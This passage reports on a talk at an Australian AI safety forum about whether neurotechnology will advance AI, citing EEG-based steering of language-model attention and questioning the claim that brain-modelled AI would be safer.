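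Bain, McCay and Avinash Singh prepared a short talk on the hypothesis for the Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026. They leave open whether neurotechnology will fundamentally advance AI. They cite a 2026 paper by Short and colleagues, on steering attention with EEG, as an early sign that brain data can improve AI models. Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much weight each piece of text gets when the model processes another, and the researchers used EEG patterns to adjust those weights. McCay says this can improve performance. But adjusting an existing model with one person's brain activity falls far short of using neuroscience to make frontier AI cheaper to build, so the paper supports only a small part of the hypothesis.

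The three also raise the possibility, suggested in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, that AI modelled on the brain would be safer. That probably depends on which features engineers copy. A robot that learned to recognise a knife from three examples instead of 3,000 would be easier to train, but no more likely to keep the knife away from a child.
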